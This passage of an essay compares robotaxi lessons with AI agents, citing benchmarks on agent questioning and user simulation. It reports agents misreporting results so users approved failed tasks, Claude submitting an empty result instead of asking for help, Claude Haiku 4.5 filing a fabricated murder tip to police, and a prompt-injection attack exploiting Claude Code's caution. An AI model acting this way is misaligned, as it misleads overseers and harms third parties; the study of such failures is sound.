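Despite the remote assistant's mistake over the school bus in Austin, people who draw lessons from robotaxis often recommend more human involvement. LawNext's *What Legal Innovators Can Learn about Agentic AI from Waymo*, for example, advises companies to let people override an agent and to specify when it must refer a decision to them.

To test whether asking questions helps, Li and colleagues required OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask the user at least one question before it acted. Task completion on the users' requests barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks that began with the full instruction, it fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction.

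Part of the problem is that agents ask about the wrong things. When the models in the main experiment could choose whether to ask, only 24% of their 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Unnecessary questions can also wear out the user's patience. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers can leave if the agent asks too many of them, and the task then counts as a failure.

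Asking for help too rarely is also a problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which examines whether agents know when to seek help, describes Claude working out that a database task was impossible and then submitting an empty result instead of asking for help.

Human checking at the end also has a weakness, because the person often depends on the agent's account of what it did. In Li and colleagues' tests, simulated users believed that 56% of 800 failed action tasks were done, but this fell to 27% once they were told what had changed on the website. Some of the mistaken approvals are understandable, since the agent had stopped where the user wanted, but agents also misreported results. A remote assistant looking through a car's cameras at least has evidence independent of the car's own description of the scene.

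Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't measure mistakes by real people. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated users of an earlier test. The simulated users were more polite and gave more complete information at the start than the people did, so real users may be harder to serve and their answers less useful. The Austin case is much more direct evidence that asking a human can introduce human error.

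### When people learn an agent's habits

A cautious habit that protects against careless people can help a determined person who knows about it. Pedestrians can exploit a car that always stops, and Rehberger exploited Claude Code's caution in a similar way. The agent refused to run an unfamiliar program that came with his web page, as its safety training required. Rehberger had expected the refusal ("This is planned and what the attacker wants," he wrote), and his attack depended on what the agent would do next.

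One attack by an expert doesn't show that ordinary users adapt in this way. Tests with simulated users can't show that either, but they do show how much an agent's success depends on how the user behaves. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, the model GLM-5.3 completed 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts when a closely related model, GLM-5.2, played the customer, but only 31.7% when a Qwen model did. The Qwen customers may have been harder to please. But the result resembles that of the planners that drove well among copies of themselves and crashed more often in other traffic, and suggests that an agent that scores well with one kind of user may not keep doing so if users change.

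Delivery robots should provide better evidence of whether people adapt, because they meet the public repeatedly on the same streets. A pavement has no lanes or traffic lights to settle who goes first, so the robots may depend on negotiation even more than cars do, though their mistakes do less harm at low speed. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked with robots through crowded city streets, describes field research in such places as limited. It cites one project that observed a commercial pilot and interviewed residents, and another that used video and found that people responded to the robots in varied ways. Such work is useful for describing encounters, but to show adaptation, researchers would have to return to the same street after months of service and count how often people block the robots or make way for them.

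### Lessons that others have drawn

Missy Cummings, who tested whether cars could detect an inflatable dummy, has proposed the broadest set of lessons. Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, lists five for any algorithm that makes decisions:

- Human errors in coding replace human errors in operation.
- AI can fail in surprising ways.
- Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.
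- Maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it.
- Organisations should consider how AI will affect the whole system around it.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits the first lesson. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model found a form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen someone matching a description that the page didn't contain. A person's omission allowed the mistake, but the model also showed poor judgement, since few people would need to be told not to invent evidence in a murder case.

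The lesson about maintenance fits Waymo's school bus recall, which followed a software update. The other three lessons are broad enough that almost any failure would seem to confirm them, so the robotaxi record is weak evidence for them.

In his talk *Agents are Robots Too*, Hu (2025), an engineer with a background in robotics, argues that a programming agent needs an environment it can observe, feedback from its actions and a development process that learns from failures. The 36 runs in which agents repeated a useless action support the point about feedback. Dong and colleagues suggest a lightweight check that would flag repeated actions when the screen hasn't changed. They haven't tested it, and a slow-loading page could trigger it by mistake.

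Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, accepts that other robots can borrow safe fallback behaviours and remote assistance from driverless cars, but doubts how far the comparison goes. It points out that people already drive billions of miles each year, which companies can record and learn from, while comparable data for other physical work is much harder to get. Data is easier to collect for software agents because researchers can rerun the same task thousands of times and change one thing at a time, as Li and colleagues did, which nobody could safely do with a child running out from behind a parked car.

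Failures on the road are also easier to notice than a software agent's mistakes. When a robotaxi blocks a street, the drivers behind it know within seconds. Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July 2026, the police website marked it as spam, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. A software agent may have more time to pause and undo a mistake, but that helps only if someone notices the mistake.
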